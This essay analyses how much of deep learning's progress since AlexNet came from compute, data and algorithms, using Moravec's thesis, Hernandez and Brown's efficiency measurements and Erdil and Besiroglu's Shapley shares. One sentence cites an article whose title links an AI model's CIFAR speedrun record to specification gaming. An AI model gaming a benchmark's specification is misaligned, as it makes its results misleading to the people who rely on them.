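# How much of the deep learning breakthrough came from compute, data and algorithms

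## The 2012 breakthrough and the problem of dividing the credit

Deep learning is the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. These networks consist of simple arithmetic units joined by weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights, example by example, until the outputs are close to the right answers. Researchers had a workable training procedure, backpropagation, by the 1980s, but for most of the next two decades only a minority of them worked on neural networks, and the leading image and speech recognition systems used other methods. Neural networks overtook these methods within a few years around 2012. Researchers still disagree about how much of the credit belongs to faster computers, larger collections of training data and better algorithms.

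### The change in image and speech recognition

The best-known event is the 2012 round of the ImageNet challenge, an annual contest in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The usual score is the top-5 error, the share of test photographs for which the correct category is not among the program's five best guesses. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a convolutional network, a type of neural network that applies the same small filters across the whole image. Their network, soon called AlexNet, reached a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012).

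The network had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights. It went through the contest's 1,281,167 training images (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*) about 90 times. This took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics processing units (GPUs), chips made for video games. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put the total at 4.7 × 10^17 arithmetic operations, or roughly 4 billion for each image on each pass.

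These figures come from more than one system. The 15.3% error came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on the full ImageNet collection of 15 million images. Averaging five networks trained only on the contest's images gave 16.4%, and a single network gave 18.2%. The operation count matches a single network, so the comparable error is 18.2%, which is still eight points lower than the runner-up's.

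The runner-up, from the University of Tokyo, used Fisher vectors, which are statistical summaries of local image features that engineers had designed by hand, and passed them to a linear classifier. Methods of this family had nearly stalled. The best entry scored 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and the best of the older methods in 2012 was no better than the winner of the year before. (The organizers had swapped 90 categories for breeds of dog, so the small step backward means little.)

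Speech recognition went through a similar change somewhat earlier, with less publicity. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, Geoffrey Hinton's group trained a speech network on GPUs in 2009 using CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running non-graphics programs on its chips. Over the next few years, deep networks replaced the older acoustic models, the components of a recognizer that link short stretches of sound to the sounds of a language. The standard score in this field is the word error rate, the share of words a recognizer gets wrong, counting substitutions, deletions and insertions.

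The older speech systems had also learned from data. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, describes Sphinx II, a 1992 recognizer that formed its word detectors automatically from hundreds of hours of recordings. In speech, deep learning therefore replaced one trained model with another, whereas in vision it replaced hand-made features with learned ones.

### Measuring the three inputs

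Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Developers often don't publish this number, so the research group Epoch AI estimated it in *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). It either counted operations from the network's design or multiplied training time by the hardware's peak speed and a guess at the fraction of that speed used, often 10%. Even estimates labeled "confident" in Epoch AI's *AI Models* database may be off by a factor of three.

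Data is easier to count, in labeled images or hours of speech, although a count ignores quality. Algorithms are everything else: the network's design, the training procedure and the many tricks that go with both. Algorithmic progress means improvement that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute or data. Measurements of it often include the effect of better data, because a cleaner dataset also reduces the compute needed and few studies can separate the two.

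The most direct way to measure what one component contributed is an ablation, an experiment that removes or reverts that component. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran several on AlexNet. Local response normalization, which reduces a unit's output when neighboring units are highly active, lowered top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points. Letting pooling regions overlap lowered it by 0.3 points.

Error points are hard to compare with hardware, and for that purpose researchers convert an improvement into compute. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which compute would have to grow, using the old method, to match what the new method achieves. If P_old(C) and P_new(C) stand for the performance of the two methods with compute C, the gain g solves

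P_old(g × C) = P_new(C).

AlexNet's rectified linear units give a rough example. Such a unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. On a small test network, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that these units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than the older tanh units. An iteration takes about as much computation with either, so the units reduced the computation needed by a factor of about six for that network at that error level, though the factor may differ elsewhere.

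Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since a reference date. A laboratory that uses ten times AlexNet's FLOP with algorithms five times as efficient as those of 2012 has fifty times AlexNet's effective compute.

Whether one multiplier is enough to describe an improvement depends on how error falls as resources grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that relates a model's error to its compute, data or size. One example is E = a × C^(−α), where E is error and C is compute. If α is 0.1, halving the error takes about a thousand times the compute. One multiplier fully describes an improvement that is scale-invariant, meaning that it saves the same factor of compute at every scale. If the improvement is scale-dependent, its compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute used, so the gain is different today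 than it was in 2012.

Erdil and Besiroglu illustrate the difficulty with an analogy. Suppose an old algorithm takes N² steps on a problem of size N, and a new one takes 1,000 × N steps. At N = 100 the new algorithm is ten times slower. At N = 1,000 the two tie, and at N = 1,000,000 the new one is a thousand times faster. Someone who discovered it when only small problems were practical would have discarded it. Its later success is due both to its inventor and to whoever made large problems practical, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit between them.

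### Why the shares are not unique

AlexNet's ingredients depended on each other. Its designers wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the older units. They also enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048 with random crops and mirror images, though the resulting examples were highly interdependent. Without this, overfitting (learning the training examples too closely to do well on new ones) would have forced them to use much smaller networks, which would have benefited less from a GPU. Dropout, an algorithm that randomly switches off half the units in certain layers during training, reduced overfitting further but roughly doubled the number of iterations, so it used more compute to get more out of limited data.

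An invented example shows how such dependence affects the division of credit. A system scores 20 at the start, 30 with only new compute, 25 with only new algorithms, and 60 with both, for a total gain of 40 points.

| Order of adding | Points to compute | Points to algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Compute, then algorithms | 10 | 30 |
| Algorithms, then compute | 35 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 22.5 | 17.5 |

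Compute alone adds 10 points and the other input alone adds 5, but together they add 40. The extra 25 points appear only when both are present, so they are credited to whichever input is added second. Compute's contribution is therefore 10 points if it is added first and 35 if it is added second, and both figures are correct.

The Shapley value, from game theory, divides credit among interacting causes by averaging each one's contribution over every order of adding them. For compute this gives ½ × (30 − 20) + ½ × (60 − 25) = 22.5 points, which splits the 25 joint points equally. With compute, data and algorithms there are six orders to average. Erdil and Besiroglu use this method to calculate their own shares. It is appealing because the shares always add up to the whole gain and inputs with identical effects receive identical credit.

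This way of dividing the credit is still a convention, and the shares it gives depend on how the inputs are grouped. Suppose the score stays at 20 unless new compute and new algorithms are both present, and then jumps to 60. Each receives half the credit. If we instead count network design and training tricks as separate inputs, and both are indispensable, compute's share drops from a half to a third, although the system has not changed. An input can be necessary and still have a modest share, so a percentage cannot settle whether lack of compute held the field back.

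### Moravec's thesis and three ways to read it

The compute-bottleneck thesis is the claim that AI progress was slow before the 2010s mainly because computers were too weak. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote its classic statements, and it still persuades people. One vision researcher's hand-crafted designs lost in 2021 to a simple system with far more pretraining compute. In a 2026 text on the blog New Savanna, the researcher traces the thesis to an essay Moravec wrote at Stanford.

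In that essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), Moravec compared a computer with the human visual system. He estimated that the visual system performs 10,000 simple operations per second, each over a whole image of a million pixels. The PDP-10, the standard machine in AI laboratories at the time, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, which made it 1.6 million times slower. After allowing for some waste in the biological method, Moravec concluded that computers fell short by a factor of about a million, and that this was one reason for the field's disappointing progress.

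Two decades later, Moravec added that general computer power had grown 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second). Research groups multiplied, budgets per machine shrank, and the savings from cheaper hardware went into more machines of the same speed. After 1990, the power available to a single program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to read text and recognize speech.

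These texts contain three different claims, and the evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

The strongest claim about compute is that more of it was sufficient, because workable methods would then follow with little further trouble. "With enough power anything will fly," Moravec wrote in 1976. A weaker claim is that compute was necessary, so that no program, however clever, could have done the job on the old machines. In the same essay, Moravec called raw power an essential ingredient missing from the thinking of the time. A third claim is that ideas and data were needed too, but the price of compute determined when the breakthrough came. Moravec took this view in *Power and Presence* (1998), where the growth of computing power sets the pace for the arrival of intelligent machines.

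John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's adviser, answered the 1976 essay in the same month with *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that more computing power would be enough, since existing ideas might fail even with a billion times the power. He also rejected the claim that more power was necessary, because he thought the computers of the time could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. But he conceded that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

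McCarthy's sharper objection was that if speed were all that was missing, a slow demonstration should be possible. By Moravec's own estimates, fully processing one picture would take 160,000 seconds, about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much machine time.

AlexNet suggests that the objection misses part of the problem. If we count one instruction as one operation and ignore memory, a 1 MIPS machine could classify a picture with the trained network in about an hour, but training the network would take some 15,000 years. Researchers lacked the compute to find the right weights, which neither man's 1976 calculation covered. These figures make the claim that compute was necessary look strong for AlexNet as built and for the machines AI researchers had, but they don't rule out reaching the same result with less compute.

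The thesis also does not hold for every machine that existed then. By Moravec's account, the largest supercomputers of 1998 ran at a few million MIPS. At 3 million MIPS, the same training run would in theory have taken under two days, while a researcher with 500 MIPS would have waited about 30 years. Actual performance could be much lower. Moravec once tried to fit a robot-mapping program onto a 4,096-processor Connection Machine and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, twice the speed of his desktop computer. Still, the comparison shows that the thesis is about affordable, usable compute, which depended partly on what institutions chose to buy.

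In the journal's *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked why, if compute is the constraint, most researchers shouldn't be dismissed and the rest given supercomputers. Moravec replied with a simple model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20, when their machines become fast enough. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have fast enough machines by year 14, but Moravec thought ten people could not do the necessary trial and error in that time. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if enormous computing power arrived overnight, which amounts to conceding that compute alone is not sufficient, but he still held that under existing conditions it was "the pacing factor for AI".

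Hanson's other, stronger objection is that Moravec drew his evidence from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought processor speed limited them, and had worked instead on problems they thought were limited by knowledge. So when the thesis does well on images and speech, it may have been tested where it was most likely to succeed. Moravec replied that intuitive intelligence needs trillions of operations per second "as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", which adds data as a second constraint.

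The timing claim yields dates only if someone knows how much compute is enough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that his estimate for the whole brain rose from one trillion operations per second to 100 trillion. The expected date moved from the mid-1980s, assuming an effort like the Apollo program, to about 2030 for a personal computer.

### The jump and the gains after it

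The causes of the 2012 jump in accuracy should be considered separately from the causes of the gains that followed. With the contest's own training images, the best top-5 error fell from 25.8% in 2011 to 16.4% in 2012, then to 11.7% in 2013 and 6.7% in 2014. Error therefore fell by 9.4 points in 2012 and by another 9.7 points over the next two years. The later drop was proportionally larger, at 59% of the remaining error compared with 36% in 2012.

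The jump was a change from one family of methods to another. Dataset growth cannot explain it, since the contest had offered more than 1.2 million training images every year since 2010 and the older methods had gained little from them. The dataset may still have been a precondition, because AlexNet's designers had to fight overfitting even with that many images. After 2012 nearly all entrants used convolutional networks, and the training images stayed the same through 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues describe how GoogLeNet, Google's winning classifier of 2014, became deeper and wider without much additional computation, which is algorithmic progress. Compute was also growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable systems doubled about every 20 months before the deep-learning era and about every six months once it began, which was faster than chips were improving.

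Most of the numerical estimates concern the period from 2012 onward. Erdil and Besiroglu measure compute and data relative to AlexNet's and count years from 2012. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown also start from AlexNet, and measured a 44-fold fall in the compute needed to match it. The compute-bottleneck thesis is about the years before 2012. Estimates that begin with AlexNet can show how fast deep learning improved once researchers had adopted it, but they are only indirect evidence of why it took so long to overtake other methods.

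## The compute needed to match AlexNet, 2012 to 2019

Image classifiers differ in both accuracy and the compute they use, which makes their efficiency hard to compare. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) held accuracy fixed and counted the operations that later networks needed to reach AlexNet's performance.

### The measurement

Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, began by training AlexNet again from public code. The target was the top-5 accuracy of this version, 79.1%, which is three or four points below the original, depending on which published result one takes. They then trained about 15 later networks on the same ImageNet images, mostly with the standard settings of the software library PyTorch, and noted when each one first matched the target. They counted in epochs, an epoch being one pass through the training images. The compute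 follows by multiplication:

training compute = FLOP per image × images per epoch × number of epochs.

AlexNet needs 0.77 billion operations per image and trained for 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, a Google network from 2019, needs 0.39 billion and matched AlexNet's accuracy in 4 epochs. Both used the same number of images per epoch, so AlexNet took (0.77 × 90) / (0.39 × 4), or about 44, times as much compute to train. These counts cover only the forward pass. Training takes about three times as many operations for every network, so the ratio stays the same.

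Hernandez and Brown got the EfficientNet figures from its authors, one of whom ran an extra experiment for them. EfficientNet needed so few epochs that rounding affects the result. If it had needed a fifth epoch, the gain would have been about 36-fold.

OpenAI's *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions*, a public list of the results, gives 3.1 teraflop/s-days for AlexNet and 0.069 for EfficientNet. A machine performing a trillion operations per second would need about three days for the first and 100 minutes for the second. The absolute figures are less certain than their ratio. The AlexNet entry equals 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP, whereas OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* calculated 5 × 10^17 from the training time. An error like this doesn't change the ratio if it affects every network by the same factor.

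The compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* takes Moore's law to mean that the price of computation halves every two years, which would have reduced the price 11-fold over the same period.

The 44-fold drop in operations and the 11-fold gain from Moore's law are separate. Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and an operation counts the same on a gaming chip from 2012 as on a data-center chip from 2019. Moore's law lowers the price of each operation. The two gains therefore multiply, and 44 times fewer operations at an eleventh of the price make the same result about 480 times cheaper. Dividing 44 by 11 would wrongly credit software with only a factor of four. The 44 also contains no gain from larger datasets, since every network learned from the same images, so it isolates algorithmic progress better than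 many other measurements do.

Counting operations leaves out some software improvements that can be large, such as lower-precision arithmetic and programs that keep a GPU busier. In DAWNBench, a Stanford contest, the cost of training a network to the accuracy of ResNet-50 (a widely used Microsoft network from 2015) fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. Hernandez and Brown found only a tenfold fall in operations for the same accuracy over four years, so most of the DAWNBench saving must have come from cheaper cloud computing, better hardware and fuller use of it.

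### Fewer passes and cheaper passes

A network can save compute by learning from fewer passes through the data or by using less compute per pass. Hernandez and Brown split the gain into these two parts for every network that held the efficiency record at some point.

| Network | Date | Epochs to target | Billion FLOP per image | Gain from fewer epochs | Gain from cheaper epochs | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
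| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | Sept. 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet v1 | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet v1 | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet, so its factor for reducing compute per epoch is below one. But it needed so few epochs to match AlexNet that it used less compute in total. The ShuffleNets needed more than twice as many epochs as GoogLeNet, but each epoch took very little compute. EfficientNet uses half as much compute per image as AlexNet and needs only four epochs.

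The table leaves out every network that set no record, including some famous ones. VGG-11, from 2014, ended with much higher accuracy than AlexNet but needed 38% more compute to reach AlexNet's level. ResNet-50 reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 2.2. GoogLeNet's record stood for two and a half years, while accuracy on ImageNet rose a great deal. The next three records went to MobileNet and the ShuffleNets, which were designed for phones. So the 16-month halving time is an average over a few uneven steps, several of which came from efforts to build networks that need little compute to run.

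### Which improvements produced the gain

Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44-fold reduction in compute to five changes. Batch normalization rescales the values inside the network so that their average and spread stay steady during training. Residual connections carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Sparsity means each unit connects to only some of the units before it. Appropriate scaling means choosing a network of the right size for the target accuracy. Architecture search uses a program to try many network designs.

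They also roughly divide the reduction in compute among the improvements behind it. They attribute GoogLeNet's factor of 4.3 to sparsity, which its designers named as their main inspiration. Dividing ShuffleNet v2's factor of 25 by 4.3 leaves 5.8 for batch normalization and residual connections together. They attribute EfficientNet's further factor of 1.8 to architecture search, and the three factors multiply to about 45. This product leaves out scaling, although shrinking ResNet-50 to a size better suited to the target cut its compute by a factor of 2.1.

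Hernandez and Brown admit that this division rests mostly on what the designers of each network said about their own work. They ran few ablations themselves, and the numbers don't agree well. The inventors of batch normalization had measured a 14-fold saving from it alone on another network, far more than the 5.8-fold saving attributed here to batch normalization and other changes combined. When Hernandez and Brown removed batch normalization from a ShuffleNet, the network did not learn at all.

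A technique may not have one fixed multiplier. Jordan (2024) tested this in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten categories. A special way of setting the initial weights cut the training needed by an early version of Jordan's network from 21 epochs to 18. Removing it from the final version raised the training needed from 9.9 epochs to 12.8. It saved about three epochs in both cases, a factor of 1.17 in the slow version and 1.29 in the fast one. All but one of the other techniques behaved similarly. If savings add rather than multiply, multiplying factors from separate experiments gives the wrong total.

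### How firm the number is

The 44-fold gain depends heavily on the last stretch of AlexNet's training. The network had already reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs. If training had stopped there, Hernandez and Brown would have calculated a 30-fold gain, so the last 0.3 points of accuracy account for about a third of the published figure.

The learning rate, which sets the size of the weight adjustments, matters even more. The usual schedule cut it by a factor of ten every 30 epochs, and many of the later networks reached the target in epoch 31, right after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline for every network except AlexNet. This hardly changed the final accuracy, but it often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold. AlexNet reached 78.8% just after its second cut, so a smoother schedule might have helped it too.

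On balance, Hernandez and Brown think 44 is too low. AlexNet's designers had optimized it for this level of accuracy, while the later networks were designed for higher accuracy and received little tuning for early learning. The new AlexNet also probably started from better initial weights than the original did. Because there are effects of this size in both directions, 44 is probably accurate to within a factor of two or so.

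Other comparisons gave gains of a similar size or larger. For ResNet-50's level of performance, 92.9% top-5 accuracy, Hernandez and Brown report a tenfold gain and a halving time of 17 months. That is close to the 16 months for AlexNet's level, but OpenAI's public list gives 17 and 0.75 teraflop/s-days for the two networks compared, a ratio of 23, which would put the halving time at under a year.

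In English-to-French translation, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched an older system called Seq2Seq three years later with 61 times less compute. Seq2Seq used 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP, and the Transformer matched it after 20% of its own 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. But the Seq2Seq entry was an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several separately trained networks, so part of the gain came from training fewer networks. The gains in Go (8 times) and Dota 2 (5 times) came from single laboratories improving their own systems within about a year, so they are weak evidence about a whole field.

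### The choice of target

Old networks compare better with new ones when the accuracy target is low, because they can reach a low target with a moderate amount of extra compute but may never reach a high one, however much compute they get. Erdil and Besiroglu show how much the target matters by calculating the halving time for several levels of top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the program's best guess is right.

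| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The halving time shrinks by a factor of more than ten from the easiest target to the hardest, and nearly all of the drop occurs above 80%. The figures come from an equation that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to published results, not from retraining old networks. In that equation, a fixed dataset limits accuracy. As the target approaches that limit, the compute that an old method needs grows without bound and the halving time tends toward zero, so the last row mainly reflects the limit. Hernandez and Brown found a halving time of 16 months at AlexNet's accuracy, which is close to 60%. The gap between their figure and the equation's figure for 60% is larger than the effect of raising the target from 60% to 80%.

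Actual training runs show the same sensitivity. The AlgoPerf benchmark fixes the network and hardware and lets entrants change only the training algorithm. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, report that none of 13 entries trained ResNet-50 to the required top-1 error of 22.6% within the time allowed. When they raised the permitted error to 24.8%, six entries succeeded, the fastest in 11% of that time.

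On a vision transformer, an image network built from the same parts as the Transformer, easing the target by about two points of error reversed the ranking of two training algorithms. An entry using NAdamW was the fastest of the four that met the strict target, taking 75% of the time allowed, while one using Schedule-Free AdamW took 88%. With the easier target, NAdamW took 51% and Schedule-Free AdamW took 27%.

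### Measurements since 2019

OpenAI planned to keep tracking efficiency records and invited outside submissions, but *Algorithmic Efficiency SOTA Submissions* (2020) has not changed since 1 June 2020, seven weeks after OpenAI created the page, and its list still ends with EfficientNet. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training Benchmark Suite Results* lists a version of the industry benchmark suite that includes ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but image classification is not among the six tasks that IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* describes for a later round.

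Recent figures for the compute needed to reach a fixed image-classification accuracy come mostly from CIFAR-10, where hobbyists and researchers compete to reach 94% as fast as possible on a single Nvidia A100 GPU. Jordan's 2024 method used 3.6 × 10^14 FLOP. The best 2011 result, 80.5%, came from a neural network that used 26 times as much compute. Because the newer method is also far more accurate, its compute-equivalent gain must be larger than 26. Jordan concludes that algorithms account for all of the progress between the two. This holds for final training runs on this small dataset, but it leaves out the many experiments on fast GPUs that went into finding the method.

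Progress here has also been faster on harder targets. In Jordan's *cifar10-airbench*, a later collection of these programs, reaching 94% accuracy takes a fifth less compute than in the 2024 paper, and reaching 96% takes less than half as much, at 3.1 × 10^15 FLOP. Standard training of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, uses ten times as much compute to reach 96%.

Training time has also fallen, from 3.29 seconds in 2024 to 1.828 seconds in July 2026, a rate that halves it in a little over two and a half years. Fulcrum's *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes the latest record, set by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, which sped up training by starting on shrunken images. Some of the gain since 2024 comes from using the GPU better, which a count of operations would not include. Competitors had already made large gains on this one small task, so the slower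 pace does not mean that algorithmic progress in general has slowed.

The AlgoPerf benchmark measures the contribution of training algorithms separately. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training*, Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) found that the winner of its first competition trained eight networks about 28% faster on average than a well-tuned baseline. The winner trained the vision transformer in 43% of the allotted time, while the baseline took 91%. These gains are small compared with a factor of 44, but the baseline was already a modern algorithm and entrants could not change the design of the network, where Hernandez and Brown found most of the improvement.

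### Why AlexNet gets no credit

To express AlexNet's own advance as a ratio of compute, one would have to know how much compute the older methods needed to reach 79.1% accuracy, and none of them had reached it. Hernandez and Brown point out that one could fit a scaling law to an older method and extrapolate, but if its curve flattens below 79.1%, the ratio is infinite.

The OpenAI researchers suspect that a new capability often represents a 100-fold gain in efficiency or more, and that their 44-fold figure may therefore greatly underestimate algorithmic progress in image classification. Their example is DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games. They write that simply enlarging it until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times AlphaGo's compute. The argument is plausible, but the numbers are guesses. OpenAI compares the pattern to the "tick-tock" cycle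 of chip manufacturing, in which a new capability first takes a great deal of compute and refinement, which the 44-fold figure measures, then reduces the amount needed.

The 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet bears on the claim that the breakthrough required more compute. AlexNet's training run would have taken 30 years on a typical researcher's machine in 1998. A 44-fold reduction shortens that to about eight months. With the algorithms of 2019 and a dataset that did not yet exist, a researcher could in principle have matched AlexNet on 1990s hardware, so the amount of compute AlexNet used was necessary only with the algorithms it used.

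Defenders of the compute-bottleneck thesis can reasonably reply that the 44-fold reduction in training compute covers only the final training run. EfficientNet came from an architecture search, which trains many candidates and discards nearly all of them. Hernandez and Brown note that such searches widen the gap between the compute used in the final run and the total used in development. Researchers may therefore have needed a lot of compute to discover the methods that later reduced the compute needed for training.

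### A 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute

Hernandez and Brown also combined their result with OpenAI's earlier finding that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go. The efficiency gain up to 2018 was 25-fold, based on ShuffleNet v2. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute between 2012 and 2018. They call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, and it depends on several assumptions.

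The estimate applies only to training runs near the 2018 peak in size, so the 300,000-fold increase in compute holds by definition. It compares these runs with scaled-up versions of 2012 models, given more compute, more parameters, enough data to avoid overfitting and some tuning, but "nothing more clever than that". The estimate also assumes, more doubtfully, that an efficiency gain measured on photographs carries over to Go and language. Hernandez and Brown expect the true factor in those areas to be higher than 25, because translation progressed faster and the estimate doesn't count the value of new capabilities.

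The product also relies on the multiplier of 25 being the same at every scale, although it was measured on runs of AlexNet's size or smaller and applied to runs 300,000 times as large. Experiments at AlexNet's accuracy cannot show whether the multiplier holds for runs that large.

Six years of Moore's law yield a factor of 8, so of the 300,000-fold growth in compute, a factor of nearly 40,000 came from larger budgets and from running more chips in parallel. Algorithms contributed a factor of 25, which is more than the factor of 8 from cheaper hardware. On a logarithmic scale, they supplied about a fifth of the growth in effective compute, and the growth in physical compute that laboratories used supplied the rest.

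## Statistical models that assign shares

Counting the operations needed to match AlexNet gives a rate of algorithmic progress, but not the shares of the rise in accuracy since 2012 that came from compute, data and algorithms. Working out those shares requires estimating how accurate networks would have become if only one of the three had changed. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated this by fitting an equation to the published results of 124 ImageNet networks and then changing its inputs one at a time.

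### An equation for ImageNet accuracy

They took at most three networks from each paper and worked out each one's training compute from its design, the size of its dataset and the number of passes over it. They left out later copies of old networks, which may benefit from newer software, and networks found by architecture search, which they expected to scale differently. The last rule excludes EfficientNet, the network behind the 44-fold figure.

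The equation combines effective compute, C, with effective data, D, which is the number of training images adjusted for how well algorithms use them. Both are on a logarithmic scale. With the fitted coefficients,

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images).

Compute and images are multiples of AlexNet's, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. The predicted top-1 accuracy is

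P = σ(C) × σ(D), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The sigmoid function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. Because the two fractions are multiplied, a large amount of one input cannot make up for a severe lack of the other. When C and D are both large, the predicted error is close to e^(−C) + e^(−D), a sum of two power laws, one in compute and one in data. Researchers had already found scaling laws of this form for language models.

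These models have no variable for algorithms, so they use the calendar year as a proxy. If 2016 networks are more accurate than 2012 networks with the same compute and number of images, the difference counts as algorithmic progress.

For AlexNet, C is 0.889 and D is 1.783, so the predicted accuracy is σ(C) × σ(D) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. The actual accuracy was about 63%. Doubling the compute alone raises the prediction from 60.7% to 62.5%, while doubling the images alone raises it only to 61.0%. Using the algorithms of a year later raises it to 63.6%. Under this model, a 2012 network trained on AlexNet's images could not exceed 85.6%, the value of σ(D), however much compute it used.

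Nearly all of the year's effect comes through C. The year coefficient in D is small, and its interval (−0.036 to 0.089) includes zero. In the fitted equation, better algorithms therefore acted mostly like extra compute and hardly like extra images.

### From coefficients to a doubling time

Algorithmic progress has doubled effective compute once the passing of time has raised C by as much as a doubling of physical compute would. If this takes T years, then

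0.159 × T = 0.154 × ln 2,

so T is 0.67 years, or about 8 months. Over a full year, algorithms are worth a 2.8-fold increase in compute. (Erdil and Besiroglu give the rate as about 101% a year, which sounds like one doubling. It is a continuously compounded rate, equal to a factor of 2.7.)

To estimate the figure's uncertainty, they refitted the equation to random resamples of their networks (bootstrapping). The mean doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.4 months. Efficiency could therefore have grown anywhere from 1.4-fold to 10-fold a year.

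Hernandez and Brown's 16 months is well inside this interval, so the two results don't conflict. Erdil and Besiroglu give two reasons why their central figure is shorter. First, AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target, which makes progress look slower. Second, GPU software libraries improved, and Hernandez and Brown's retrained networks all benefited from the newer ones. The second reason is weak, because both papers count operations, which captures little of the gain from faster libraries.

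### The shares

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to divide the credit for the improvement from an old network to a new one among the year, the compute and the number of images. The table shows some of their results. ResNeXt-101 is a larger 2016 relative of ResNet-50, and BiT-L is a very large network from the same family, which Google trained in 2019. ViT-H/14 (2020) and ViT-e (2022) are Google's vision transformers.

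| From | To | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 65% | 35% | no new data |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 71% | 29% | no new data |
| AlexNet | ViT-H/14 | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-H/14 | 35% | 43% | 21% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30% | 42% | 28% |

Algorithms get about two thirds of the credit for the gains in the first few years after AlexNet and less than a third for the gains in the years after ResNeXt-101. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* summarizes the results as roughly 45% compute, 45% algorithms and 10% data. This split fits the comparisons of AlexNet with the vision transformers, but not the earlier or later pairs of models. Measuring the gains in log-odds instead of percentage points changes each share by at most about 2.5 points.

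Erdil and Besiroglu also list accuracy gains beside the shares. They give 23.7 points for AlexNet to ResNet-50 and 24.0 for AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, but their other rows imply 13.8 and 17.6, so 23.7 and 24.0 are probably misprints.

The equation assumes a constant rate of algorithmic progress, because Erdil and Besiroglu had too few networks, most of them recent, to estimate a separate rate for each year. Each year therefore adds 0.159 to C, the equivalent of 2.8 times more compute, and each factor's share depends on how fast compute grew. The falling share of algorithms is therefore not evidence that researchers ran out of ideas.

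Suppose a network comes four years after AlexNet and uses ten times the compute. The four years add 0.64 to C and the extra compute adds 0.35, so algorithms supply 64% of the increase. For a network eight years after AlexNet with 10,000 times the compute, the eight years add 1.27 and the extra compute adds 1.42, so algorithms supply 47%. If compute quadruples every year, as Epoch AI estimates it did for notable systems in the deep-learning era, compute supplies 57% of the increase over any period.

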